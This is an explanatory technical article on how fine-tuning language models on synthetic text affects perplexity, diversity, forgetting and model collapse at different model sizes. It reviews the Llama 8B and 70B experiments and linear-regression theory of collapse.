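# Model size and the effects of fine-tuning on synthetic data

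## What is measured when a model is fine-tuned on generated text?

Fine-tuning on synthetic data means further training an existing language model on text that a language model wrote. The practice is now routine. A chapter of *The RLHF Book* (Manning) describes a move in instruction tuning from fairly small human-written datasets to large synthetic ones. Researchers have asked how such training affects a model, and whether the effects differ between large and small models. Their answers are hard to compare without knowing how each researcher defined size and damage.

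A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training, and model size is the number of parameters. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides training into stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of mostly web text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same objective on a collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. The objective doesn't depend on who wrote the responses, so a developer can replace human answers with generated ones without changing the rest of the procedure.

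A program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from the model's distribution and appending it. Lowering a setting called temperature shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example with four candidate tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top candidate's probability from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts the least likely one's from 0.08 to 0.02. Synthetic data can therefore lack unusual wording even before a model is trained on it.

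### From prompt to fine-tuned model

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, used a pipeline typical of the field. They started with Databricks-Dolly-15K, about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers, and set a tenth of it aside for testing. They had language models, called source models, write new answers to the remaining 13,500 prompts, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 1,024 tokens. They then removed the few examples that were too long and fine-tuned the target models on the rest for three passes. Because fine-tuning on any text changes a model, they also fine-tuned copies of each target on the original human answers, to measure how much of the change came from the text being synthetic.

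Other pipelines filter much more strictly and also generate the prompts. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates a large bank of candidate instructions, keeps a small selection, and passes it to a strong labeler for verified answers. The source here is a chain of components, and the one that writes the answers may differ in size from the one that writes the instructions.

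### Which size?

The size of the model being fine-tuned (the target) is easily confused with the size of the model that generated the text (the source). Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their source models fell into three brackets of 5 to 15 billion, 50 to 150 billion, and over 400 billion parameters. The top bracket includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which they list no parameter count, so its lower bound is partly an assumption.

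The 70-billion target was tuned on data from all three source-size brackets, but the 8-billion target was tuned only on data from the lowest. A reader can isolate the effect of source size only for the 70-billion target, and the effect of target size only with data from small sources. Comparing the two models, each tuned on its own answers, changes both source size and target size at once.

The gap between the source model and the target model is also a variable. It is zero for self-generated data, which the target writes before fine-tuning and to which it already assigns high probability. A much larger source may write answers that the target could not have produced. Two experiments with the same target can therefore involve quite different learning problems.

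Then there is the number of weights that the fine-tuning actually trains. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the formula for one weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $\tilde{d}$ columns:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

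Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\tilde{d}$ columns, the rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. Training updates $r(d+\tilde{d})$ numbers instead of $d\tilde{d}$. For a square matrix 4,096 wide at rank 16, the setting that Schaffelder and Gatt used, there are 131,072 trained weights and 16.8 million frozen ones, a ratio of 0.8%. Doubling the width doubles the trained weights but quadruples the frozen ones, so the ratio falls to 0.4%. The reduction can be far larger. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold reduction for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, leaving about 17.5 million weights to train.

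The same LoRA settings amount to different interventions on a small and a large model, because the large model has more trained weights in absolute terms but fewer in proportion to its size. Schaffelder and Gatt caution that LoRA may make a model adapt less to its data than full fine-tuning would.

Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), these models replace a block of the network with parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function sends each token to a few of them. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the weights that process a given token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones. The amount of computation depends on the active count and memory use depends on the total, according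 to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A comparison of model sizes can change greatly depending on whether it uses total or active parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 116.8 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters for the larger model, and 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion for the smaller. The larger model therefore has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) holds active parameters fixed at 81.8 million across eleven models while varying the total from 81.8 million to 764.6 million, so a chart with active parameters on the horizontal axis would put all eleven at the same position on that axis.

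### Perplexity and the other outcomes

Perplexity expresses how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, the form in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(w_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

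Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, each given the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. Jurafsky and Martin's version multiplies the probabilities to get 1/256, inverts the product, and takes the fourth root, which also gives 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

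If the last token is instead a rare name with probability 1/1,024, that one token raises the perplexity from 4 to 16. Because of this sensitivity, Schaffelder and Gatt report medians in some comparisons and remove outliers in others. It is also a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a mean perplexity reported without any mention of outliers.

A perplexity always has two parts, the model that scores and the text that it scores. "Perplexity went up after fine-tuning" is incomplete until both are known. Schaffelder and Gatt compute it in two ways that are easy to confuse:

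- The original model scores text that the fine-tuned model wrote. A low value means that the fine-tuned model keeps to wording the original already found likely. A fall can be a sign that its output has narrowed.
- The fine-tuned model scores held-out text that people wrote. A low value means that it predicts human language well, so here a fall is good news.

Perplexity also depends on the number of tokens, and different models split text into tokens differently. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing perplexities only between models with the same tokenizer. A model normally keeps its tokenizer when it is fine-tuned, but models from different families often use different ones.

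Low surprise is only one thing to want from a model, and studies of generated data follow four other outcomes besides perplexity:

- Diversity: the overlap of short word sequences between responses (Self-BLEU, where more overlap means less diversity), or the average distance in meaning between sentences, computed from their numerical embeddings.
- Ability: accuracy on tasks with known answers, such as MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas.
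- Refusal: the share of harmful requests that the model declines, or a harmfulness score that a second model, the judge, gives to each response.
- Broad misalignment: the share of harmful or hostile answers to unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

The two measures of refusal can give different results. On the scale that Schaffelder and Gatt used, 1 stands for a refusal or a safe response and 5 for detailed, usable help that violates policy. A model that stops refusing and instead gives vague answers to harmful questions would have a low refusal rate but score only near the middle of that scale. Their judge was the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama, the starting point of one of their two targets, which could affect comparisons between the two.

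### One round or many

The work described so far covers a single round of generating data, fine-tuning once, and measuring the result. Other work repeats this cycle, with a model from each round generating data for the next. A central choice is then what to do with the earlier data.

Under replacement, each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data, so from the second model onward no real text remains. The early papers on collapse assumed this regime. Under accumulation, each round adds its output to a growing pool that still contains the real data. If every round adds as much text as the real set contains, the real share falls to a half after one round and a tenth after nine. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that accumulation is closer to reality because people don't delete existing web text after training a model. They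 had pretraining in mind, but a company that fine-tunes on its own model's output can choose either regime.

Accumulation adds a complication because later models train on more data than earlier ones. A variant sometimes called accumulate-subsample removes this difference by training each model on a fixed-size sample from the pool.

Results also depend on the weights each round starts from. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that the same loop covers repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model. An experimenter can keep training the previous round's model, so that any damage passes on through both its weights and its generated text. Alternatively, each round can start from the same base model, as in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, so that damage can pass on only through the generated text.

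### What counts as model collapse

Xie and Hu define model collapse as a decline in generative models' performance as successive generations are trained on more and more synthetic data. This common definition doesn't specify which kind of performance declines, by how much, or compared with what. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, sometimes several in one paper. The table lists them in plainer words and shows whether each counts the same example, a linear regression, as collapse under each regime.

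| Collapse means that... | Accumulation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. error on real data rises catastrophically | no | yes |
| 2. error on real data rises at all | yes | yes |
| 3. error on real data grows without bound | no | yes |
| 4. the variance of the output shrinks towards zero | no | no |
| 5. the scaling law changes, so that error no longer falls with more data as it does with real data | yes | yes |
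| 6. whole clusters of the real data vanish or blur together | no | no |
| 7. rare content disappears | no | no |
| 8. output appears that has no basis in the real data | no | no |

In a simple example, a first model estimates the coefficients of a linear relation from real data, with some random error. It then generates new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model fits those. Under replacement, each round adds another independent error of the same typical size, so after $n$ fits the expected squared error is $n$ times that of the first model. Under accumulation, the newest labels make up only $1/n$ of the pool at the $n$th fit, so the new error is divided by $n$. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... times that of the first model, and this sum never exceeds its limit of π²/6, about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this limit in 2024. These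 figures exclude noise in the test labels.

Under accumulation, the error rises and settles about 64% above its starting value. The same curve counts as model collapse under definition 2 but not under definition 3.

Researchers have had this disagreement over real experiments. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator with accumulating data, saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off, and called the result collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same figure as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the dispute to definitions, because Alemohammad's group counted any rise in error as collapse while Gerstgrasser's group counted only unbounded growth.

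The eight definitions fall into three groups. Definitions 1 to 3 concern error on real data, definition 5 concerns a stalled scaling law, and the others concern changes in the distribution of the model's output, such as the loss of rare content. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) objects that definitions based on error tend to obscure such changes. This seems right for language, because rare content contributes little to any average, so a model could lose much of it with little change in overall perplexity.

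Definitions of model collapse that measure error can still use different baselines. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed when its error is significantly larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* looks instead for a drop in held-out performance. A model trained on 10,000 human answers and 10,000 generated ones may well beat a model trained on only the 10,000 human answers and still do clearly worse than one trained on 20,000 human answers. The first definition would count this model as collapsed, even though adding the generated data improved it.

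## How does one round of fine-tuning shift perplexity and diversity at different sizes?

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the distribution that its training text came from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match. Training on a data set amounts to reducing the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. The effect of one round should therefore depend on how far the text is from what the model would already write, a distance that is close to zero for self-generated data.

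### What a model learns from its own text

Suppose a model answers a prompt at temperature 1, so that a program draws every token from the model's own unaltered probabilities. Fine-tuning on a response $y$ moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that makes $y$ more probable. Averaged over all the responses the model could have written, that direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

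Training on a response changes the weights to make that response more likely, but the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so these changes cancel on average. This argument holds for a model of any size.

In practice the cancellation is incomplete. A data set is a finite sample, and a model trained on it for several passes learns its chance patterns. Developers also often alter the sampling. Besides the temperature of 0.7, Schaffelder and Gatt used a top-p setting of 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. If a model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The first two add up to 0.95, so the top-p cut removes the third token and rescales the other two to 0.86 and 0.14.

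If a tuned model learned these new probabilities exactly, the original model's perplexity on the tuned model's output would fall from 2.23 to 1.71, because the unlikely third token no longer appears. The tuned model's perplexity would be infinite on text where that token still appears a tenth of the time, because it gives the token zero probability. A real network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so its perplexity would rise but stay finite. Self-generated data should therefore lower perplexity on the model's output and raise it on human text.

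In this example, sampling noise reduces diversity less than the altered sampling does. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent draws for the same context coincide. For single tokens it is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.54 for the original model and 0.75 after the altered sampling, a ratio of 1.40. The paper also shows that noise alone narrows a model, because if the fitted probabilities are right on average, random variation between fits can only raise the expected collision probability. But a model that copied the token frequencies in 20 unaltered draws would have an expected ratio of only 1.04.

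Model size can still matter, because a larger model may be more confident. If it gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the most likely token alone passes the top-p threshold at the same settings, and the other two are removed. The collision ratio is then 1.23, lower than in the first example, even though the model has lost all of its variety at that point in the text. Whether confident models narrow more or less depends on the measure, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect large models to avoid narrowing.

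### The 8B and 70B Llama experiment

Schaffelder and Gatt provide the most direct comparison of target sizes. They trained Llama targets with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, using identical LoRA settings and the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Each single-source training set came entirely from one Llama 3.1 model with 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. Each multi-source set divided the prompts among four models in the same size bracket, including the Llama. The other three models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 10B in the small bracket, and Qwen 2.5 72B, Command R+ and Mistral Large in the medium one. In the large bracket, they were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model listed at 685 billion total parameters.

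Before any fine-tuning, the 8B target model had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of the other small models and 7.04 on the human answers. The 70B target's medians were 1.21 on its own answers, 2.11 on those of the other medium models and 5.44 on the human answers. Outliers raised the 8B's mean on the human answers to about 533,000.

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found lower perplexity on model-written answers than on human ones, with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B as the scoring models. The newer figures show the same pattern at 70 billion parameters. The relative gap is somewhat smaller for the larger Llama, whose perplexity on human text is 4.5 times its perplexity on its own answers, compared with 5.3 times for the 8B model.

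The table gives their results after fine-tuning. Both perplexities are means over about 1,500 held-out prompts, with outliers removed. Lexical diversity runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a response repeats less of its wording.

| Target | Fine-tuned on answers by | Original model's perplexity on tuned model's output | Tuned model's perplexity on human text | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
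| 8B | (not fine-tuned) | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 |
| 8B | itself | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 |
| 8B | four small models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 |
| 8B | humans | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 |
| 70B | (not fine-tuned) | 1.20 | 5.94 | 78.1 |
| 70B | Llama 8B | 1.27 | 6.88 | 73.8 |
| 70B | itself | 1.15 | 5.86 | 75.8 |
| 70B | Llama 405B | 1.17 | 5.71 | 77.5 |
| 70B | four small models | 1.38 | 5.11 | 75.1 |
| 70B | four medium models | 1.26 | 4.42 | 77.4 |
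| 70B | four large models | 1.42 | 4.86 | 78.8 |
| 70B | humans | 2.41 | 3.68 | 80.6 |

The 8B model behaves as the sampling example predicts. After training on its own answers, its output became less surprising to the original model, and human text became a third more surprising to it. The 70B's output also narrowed. The average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 23% for the 70B's output and 12% for the 8B's, though I wouldn't rely on differences of a few hundredths. But the 70B's perplexity on human text barely changed, and the drop from 5.94 to 5.86 isn't statistically significant.

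That contrast is the best evidence here that fine-tuning a model on its own text does less harm when the model is larger, though the source model's size increased along with the target's.

When both models were fine-tuned on the same text, perplexity on human text changed less for the 70B than for the 8B, whether it rose or fell. Text from the 8B Llama raised it by 33% for the 8B and 16% for the 70B. Text from the four small models lowered it by 17% and 14%, respectively, and human text lowered it by 48% and 38%. One possible reason is that the 70B was already better at predicting human text. Another is LoRA, since the same rank trains a smaller share of a larger model's weights. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

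Human data had by far the largest effect on the targets' own output, and size made almost no difference to it. The original model's perplexity roughly doubled at both sizes, rising by a factor of 2.06 for the 8B and 2.01 for the 70B. The raw increases, 1.38 and 1.21, make the shift look bigger in the smaller model because the two started from different baselines. Raw differences in perplexity will often mislead in this way when the models differ in size.

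Fine-tuning on multi-source data raised the score by 5% to 18% for the 70B and by 6% for the 8B. Schaffelder and Gatt write that the increase was significant except for the 70B, but their table marks it as significant for the 70B in all three multi-source conditions, and the numbers agree with the table. The mixtures also lowered perplexity on human text in every case, so a mixture of models seems to be a better stand-in for human writing than a single Llama. The mixtures differ from the single-source sets in response style and safety training as well as in the number of sources, and Schaffelder and Gatt caution against crediting diversity alone.

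### What the size of the source changes

When the 70B Llama was fine-tuned on text from a single model, the 8B Llama was a worse source than either the 70B itself or the 405B. Fine-tuning on the 8B's text made the 70B worse at predicting human text, raised its output's perplexity under the original model, and lowered that output's lexical diversity by over four points. Using the 70B's own text avoided most of this damage, and the 405B's text had effects close to those of the 70B's own.

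Lexical diversity in the tuned 70B rose with source size. From the smallest source to the largest, it increased by 3.7 points with both single-source and multi-source data, and Schaffelder and Gatt found every step between adjacent brackets significant. Among the Llamas, larger models also wrote more varied training text, with scores of 75.8, 77.1 and 79.6 in order of size. But the averages for the three brackets, 82.3, 80.3 and 82.0, don't differ significantly, so the diversity of the training text can't explain the trend for mixtures. Something else about larger sources must contribute, and the study doesn't identify it.

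Human answers scored 89.2 for diversity, higher than those from any source model. They were also much shorter, averaging 79 tokens, compared with averages of 165 to 308 for the source models. The difference in length may explain part of the diversity gap, since longer responses have more room for repetition.

Vocabulary also differs more between humans and models than between models of different sizes. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted Heaps' law, $V(n) = Kn^{\beta}$, where $V(n)$ is the number of distinct words in a text of $n$ tokens. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.62 for the human answers and between 0.53 and 0.58 for every model. At a million tokens, the fitted curves give about 64,000 distinct words for humans and about 43,000 for each of the three Llamas, which range from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

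Whether fine-tuning reduces diversity depends on how diversity is measured. When wording was compared across a sample of 100 responses, instead of within each response, the 8B tuned on human data had the lowest score of all the 8B versions (52.1, compared with 55.1 before tuning). On the 70B, human data and the large-model mixture gave higher scores on this measure. Diversity of meaning stayed between 0.945 and 0.970 in every condition, with no significant differences.

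These results all come from two target models in one family. Testing a third size would be very useful, because two sizes aren't enough to distinguish a trend with size from a quirk of either model.

### Does low-perplexity text cause less forgetting?

If generated text changes a model less, the model might also keep more of its existing abilities. Researchers call the loss of those abilities forgetting, and usually measure it as a drop in accuracy on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

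Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on Python programming problems (MBPP) or competition mathematics (MATH), using either the reference solutions or solutions the model had generated itself. To collect the model's solutions, they sampled up to 32 answers per problem and kept the correct ones. On MBPP, Llama 3 8B's average perplexity was 4.83 on the reference solutions and 1.16 on its own.

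Training on reference solutions caused much more forgetting than training on self-generated ones. After training on the MBPP reference solutions, performance on other tasks fell by 38% for the 2B and 35% for the 8B. With self-generated solutions, it fell by 8% for the 2B and rose by 3% for the 8B. After training on MATH, it fell by 37% for the 2B and 14% for the 8B with reference solutions, while with self-generated solutions it fell by about 2% for the 2B and did not fall for the 8B. The smaller model did worse in all four comparisons, but it also comes from a different family.

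To check whether perplexity itself was responsible, Wu and colleagues kept the reference solutions but excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) from the training loss. This removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the text. Fine-tuning then no longer lowered the 2B model's MBPP score, which had previously fallen by 38%. This is a good test, since nobody had rewritten the solutions.

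Two of the paper's controls weaken this conclusion. Dropping a random quarter of the tokens also cut the loss from 38% to under 9%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing high-perplexity ones. Lowering the learning rate from 2e-5 to 1e-7 cut the loss on unmasked solutions to 5% for the 2B model and under 2% for the 8B. Much of the forgetting came from aggressive training, and high-perplexity text made it worse.

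Wu and colleagues also had Gemma 2 9B select which tokens to drop for the 2B. The 2B then lost about 4% on other tasks and 7% on MBPP itself, but lost nothing on either when it selected its own tokens. They suggest this is because some tokens that are easy for the 9B are hard for the 2B.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results from self-generated data in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), using correct answers written either by the model being trained or by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

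| Target | Answers by | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | itself | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 70B | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 70B | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | itself | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 70B | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 70B | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |

Self-generated answers caused less forgetting in only three of the six comparisons with the small targets. The larger targets didn't forget less than the small ones when trained on answers from the same 70B source. The Llama 8B lost more accuracy than the 1B on all three tasks, and the two Qwen models lost about the same amount. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-4 for the small targets and 5e-6 for the large ones. A rate 20 times lower would be expected to reduce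 forgetting in the larger models, though they may also have had more accuracy to lose.

The zero-gradient argument may explain why training a model on its own answers might not protect it from forgetting. The gradients cancel only for unfiltered text from the current weights, and after the first updates, a fixed data set no longer comes from those weights. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Qwen 1.5B and 7B write fresh answers at the start of each pass over the prompts. Both models then forgot little or nothing on the two tasks tested, and their target accuracy was comparable to or better than after training on the 70B model's answers.

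Keeping only correct answers also shifts the data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that discarding a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. That divergence equals the negative logarithm of the share of answers that were correct, so it grows as correct answers become rarer, from 0.69 if the model solves a problem half the time to 4.6 if it solves it once in a hundred attempts. A larger model usually solves more problems, so its filtered answers should stay closer to what it already does. This seems a plausible way for model size to affect forgetting, but none of these experiments isolates it.

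Studies disagree on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured a tuned model's KL divergence from the original on the new task's prompts. This accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in their language model experiments. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well in the classifier. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their experiments, equivalent to about 27% of the variation. For example, Qwen 1.5B's KL divergence was about three times as large after training on the 70B model's MMLU answers as after training on its own, yet it forgot slightly less.

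Shenfeld and colleagues used language models with 3 billion parameters in their main experiment, and they say that behavior at frontier scale is unknown. Wu and colleagues tested no models above 10 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues tested none above 8 billion. The evidence supports a link between unfamiliar text and forgetting in small models, but it doesn't establish that the link weakens as models grow.

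### Fine-tuning can also restore diversity

Skobelev and colleagues dispute the idea that supervised fine-tuning inherently narrows a model. They fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on human survey responses and on human solutions to coding problems, then divided each model's collision probability by that of the human data. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people.

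Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys. After fine-tuning on enough human responses, all four came close to 1. On the coding problems, where programs were compared by structural similarity instead of exact matches, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved them toward 1 from both sides, making some models more varied and others less.

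Their theory explains the direction. For a data distribution $p$ and a model distribution $q$, the collision probabilities $C$ satisfy

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

As a model fits the data better, its diversity must approach that of the data. This guarantee applies to models of any size, but it is loose, because ensuring that the diversity gap stays below 0.1 requires a KL divergence of 0.01 or less.

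The inequality also applies to synthetic data, but it is less reassuring there. If a source model wrote the text at a low temperature, which makes text less diverse, the target approaches that lower diversity. This fits the Llama results, where fine-tuning on human answers raised lexical diversity within responses at both sizes and fine-tuning on the targets' own answers lowered it.

Training on human data can also make a model's answers less diverse when the task allows little variation. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the MBPP reference solutions and then had it answer 100 mathematics questions four times each. Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between answers, rose from 20 to 40. Dropping the high-perplexity tokens prevented forgetting but did not preserve diversity, as Self-BLEU was still 41.

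## What does theory predict about model size and collapse?

Fine-tuning experiments rarely cover more than two or three model sizes, and something else usually changes along with the size. A mathematical analysis can vary size freely while holding everything else fixed, but it has to replace the language model with something much simpler. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The paper defines model collapse as a stalled scaling law, where error on real data stops falling as the training set grows.

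### A floor that more data cannot lower

The training set has $n$ examples with $d$ features each. A share $p_1$ of the examples is real and the remaining share $p_2$ is synthetic. The inputs follow the same distribution in both parts, but the real and synthetic labels follow different rules, each defined by its own set of weights. Every label also carries random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The mismatch $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the two rules' labels for the same input, before noise. The model trains on the mixture, and its test error is its average squared distance from the real rule.

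If the features are independent with equal variance, and examples outnumber features, the error of an ordinary least-squares fit is approximately

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2\phi}{1-\phi} + \left(p_2^2 + p_1p_2\,\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\right)c^2, \qquad \phi = \frac{d}{n}$$

The first term is the usual error from noisy labels, and the last arises because real and synthetic examples disagree. Both shrink as data accumulates. The term $p_2^2c^2$ does not shrink if the proportion of synthetic data stays the same. For example, suppose there is one feature, which the real rule multiplies by 2 and the synthetic rule multiplies by 3. With unlimited data, of which 10% is synthetic, the best-fitting multiplier is 2.1. This is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01 for a feature with variance 1.

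The table applies the formula with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a synthetic share of 10%. The last column shows the error from training on only the real 90% of the examples.

| Examples per feature | All real | 10% synthetic, c² = 1 | 10% synthetic, c² = 0.1 | Synthetic part discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.131 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0111 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |

With 10 examples per feature, the poorer synthetic data ($c^2 = 1$) raises the error by 18% over an all-real set of the same size. With 100 times as much data, the error is 11 times the all-real figure, and the floor accounts for 0.010 of the total error of 0.011. Keeping the better synthetic data ($c^2 = 0.1$) rather than discarding it lowers the error in the small set but raises it in the large one. So the same generated text can help or hurt depending on the size of the training set, even before taking model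 size into account.

Dohmatob and colleagues emphasize that one synthetic example per thousand can be enough for "strong" collapse. At that proportion, the scaling law does level off at a floor that more data can't remove, but the floor is only a millionth of $c^2$. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal 1, label noise would remain the larger source of error until there were about a million examples per feature.

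They also find that giving real examples more weight doesn't generally solve the problem. Repeatedly mixing in real data can solve it, but only if the supply of real data grows at least as fast as the supply of synthetic data.

### Adding model size

Dohmatob and colleagues model size by putting a random projection in front of the regression. A fixed random matrix turns the $d$ input features into $m$ new ones, and training adjusts only the $m$ weights on those. The width $m$ represents the size of the target model, while the source model appears only through $c^2$.

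With unlimited data and the same simple features, a little algebra gives the effect of width. Let $r^2$ be the average squared real label before noise. A model of width $m \le d$ can represent, on average, a share $m/d$ of any rule, so its error is

$$E = r^2\left(1-\frac{m}{d}\right) + p_2^2c^2\,\frac{m}{d}$$

The first part of the error comes from what the model is too small to learn about the real rule, and the second from what it has wrongly learned from the synthetic one. A larger model learns more of both rules, so the first part shrinks and the second grows. With $r^2 = c^2 = 1$ and a 10% synthetic share, raising the width from a tenth of $d$ to half of $d$ increases the second part from 0.001 to 0.005, but the total error falls from 0.901 to 0.505. A larger model can therefore amplify collapse and still have a much lower total error, which a statement such as "larger models suffer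 more" can obscure.

In this example, the total error rises with width only if $p_2^2c^2$ exceeds $r^2$. If all the data is synthetic, that means the synthetic rule is so bad that always predicting zero would have a lower error.

When data is limited, the comparison between $m$ and $n$ also matters. At the interpolation threshold, $m = n$, the model has just enough weights to fit every training label exactly, including the noise and the synthetic mistakes. Fitting them all with no capacity to spare takes extreme weights, and the test error spikes. The theory makes different predictions on the two sides:

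- With more examples than weights ($m < n$), a larger model amplifies collapse if the synthetic data is poor enough.
- With more weights than examples ($m > n$), additional width can soften collapse but can't eliminate it. As the width grows without limit, the model approaches an ordinary linear model trained on the same contaminated data.

The paper uses the phrase "beyond the interpolation threshold" in two senses, which can be confusing. The abstract uses it for large models, while the discussion of the language-model experiment uses it for large data sets, where the prediction is the opposite. Increasing a model's width and increasing its training set move it across the threshold in opposite directions.

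Dohmatob and colleagues analyzed a case with 600 features and 500 training examples, varying the model's width, the quality of the synthetic data and the number of synthetic examples. With only 50 synthetic examples, the widest models performed best if the synthetic data was good, but the best width was smaller if the data was poor. With 200 or 400 synthetic examples, large models were still better only when the synthetic data was high quality, and collapse was worse overall.

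### Tests on trained networks

A random projection leaves most of the network untrained, so the theory should be tested on networks that learn all their weights. Dohmatob and colleagues tested it with shallow networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and report that the results agree with the theory.

Their language experiment used GPT-2 models of 124, 166 and 204 million parameters and BabiStories, a collection of simple stories. The source was always a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, while the target size varied. On small amounts of synthetic text, the larger targets had lower test loss. As the number of training tokens grew, the ranking reversed.

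This result is stronger than a widening gap because the larger models became worse in absolute terms. By the reasoning above, that happens when the extra detail a larger model picks up is more often wrong than right. This seems plausible here, because much of that detail in the small source's stories would be the source's quirks.

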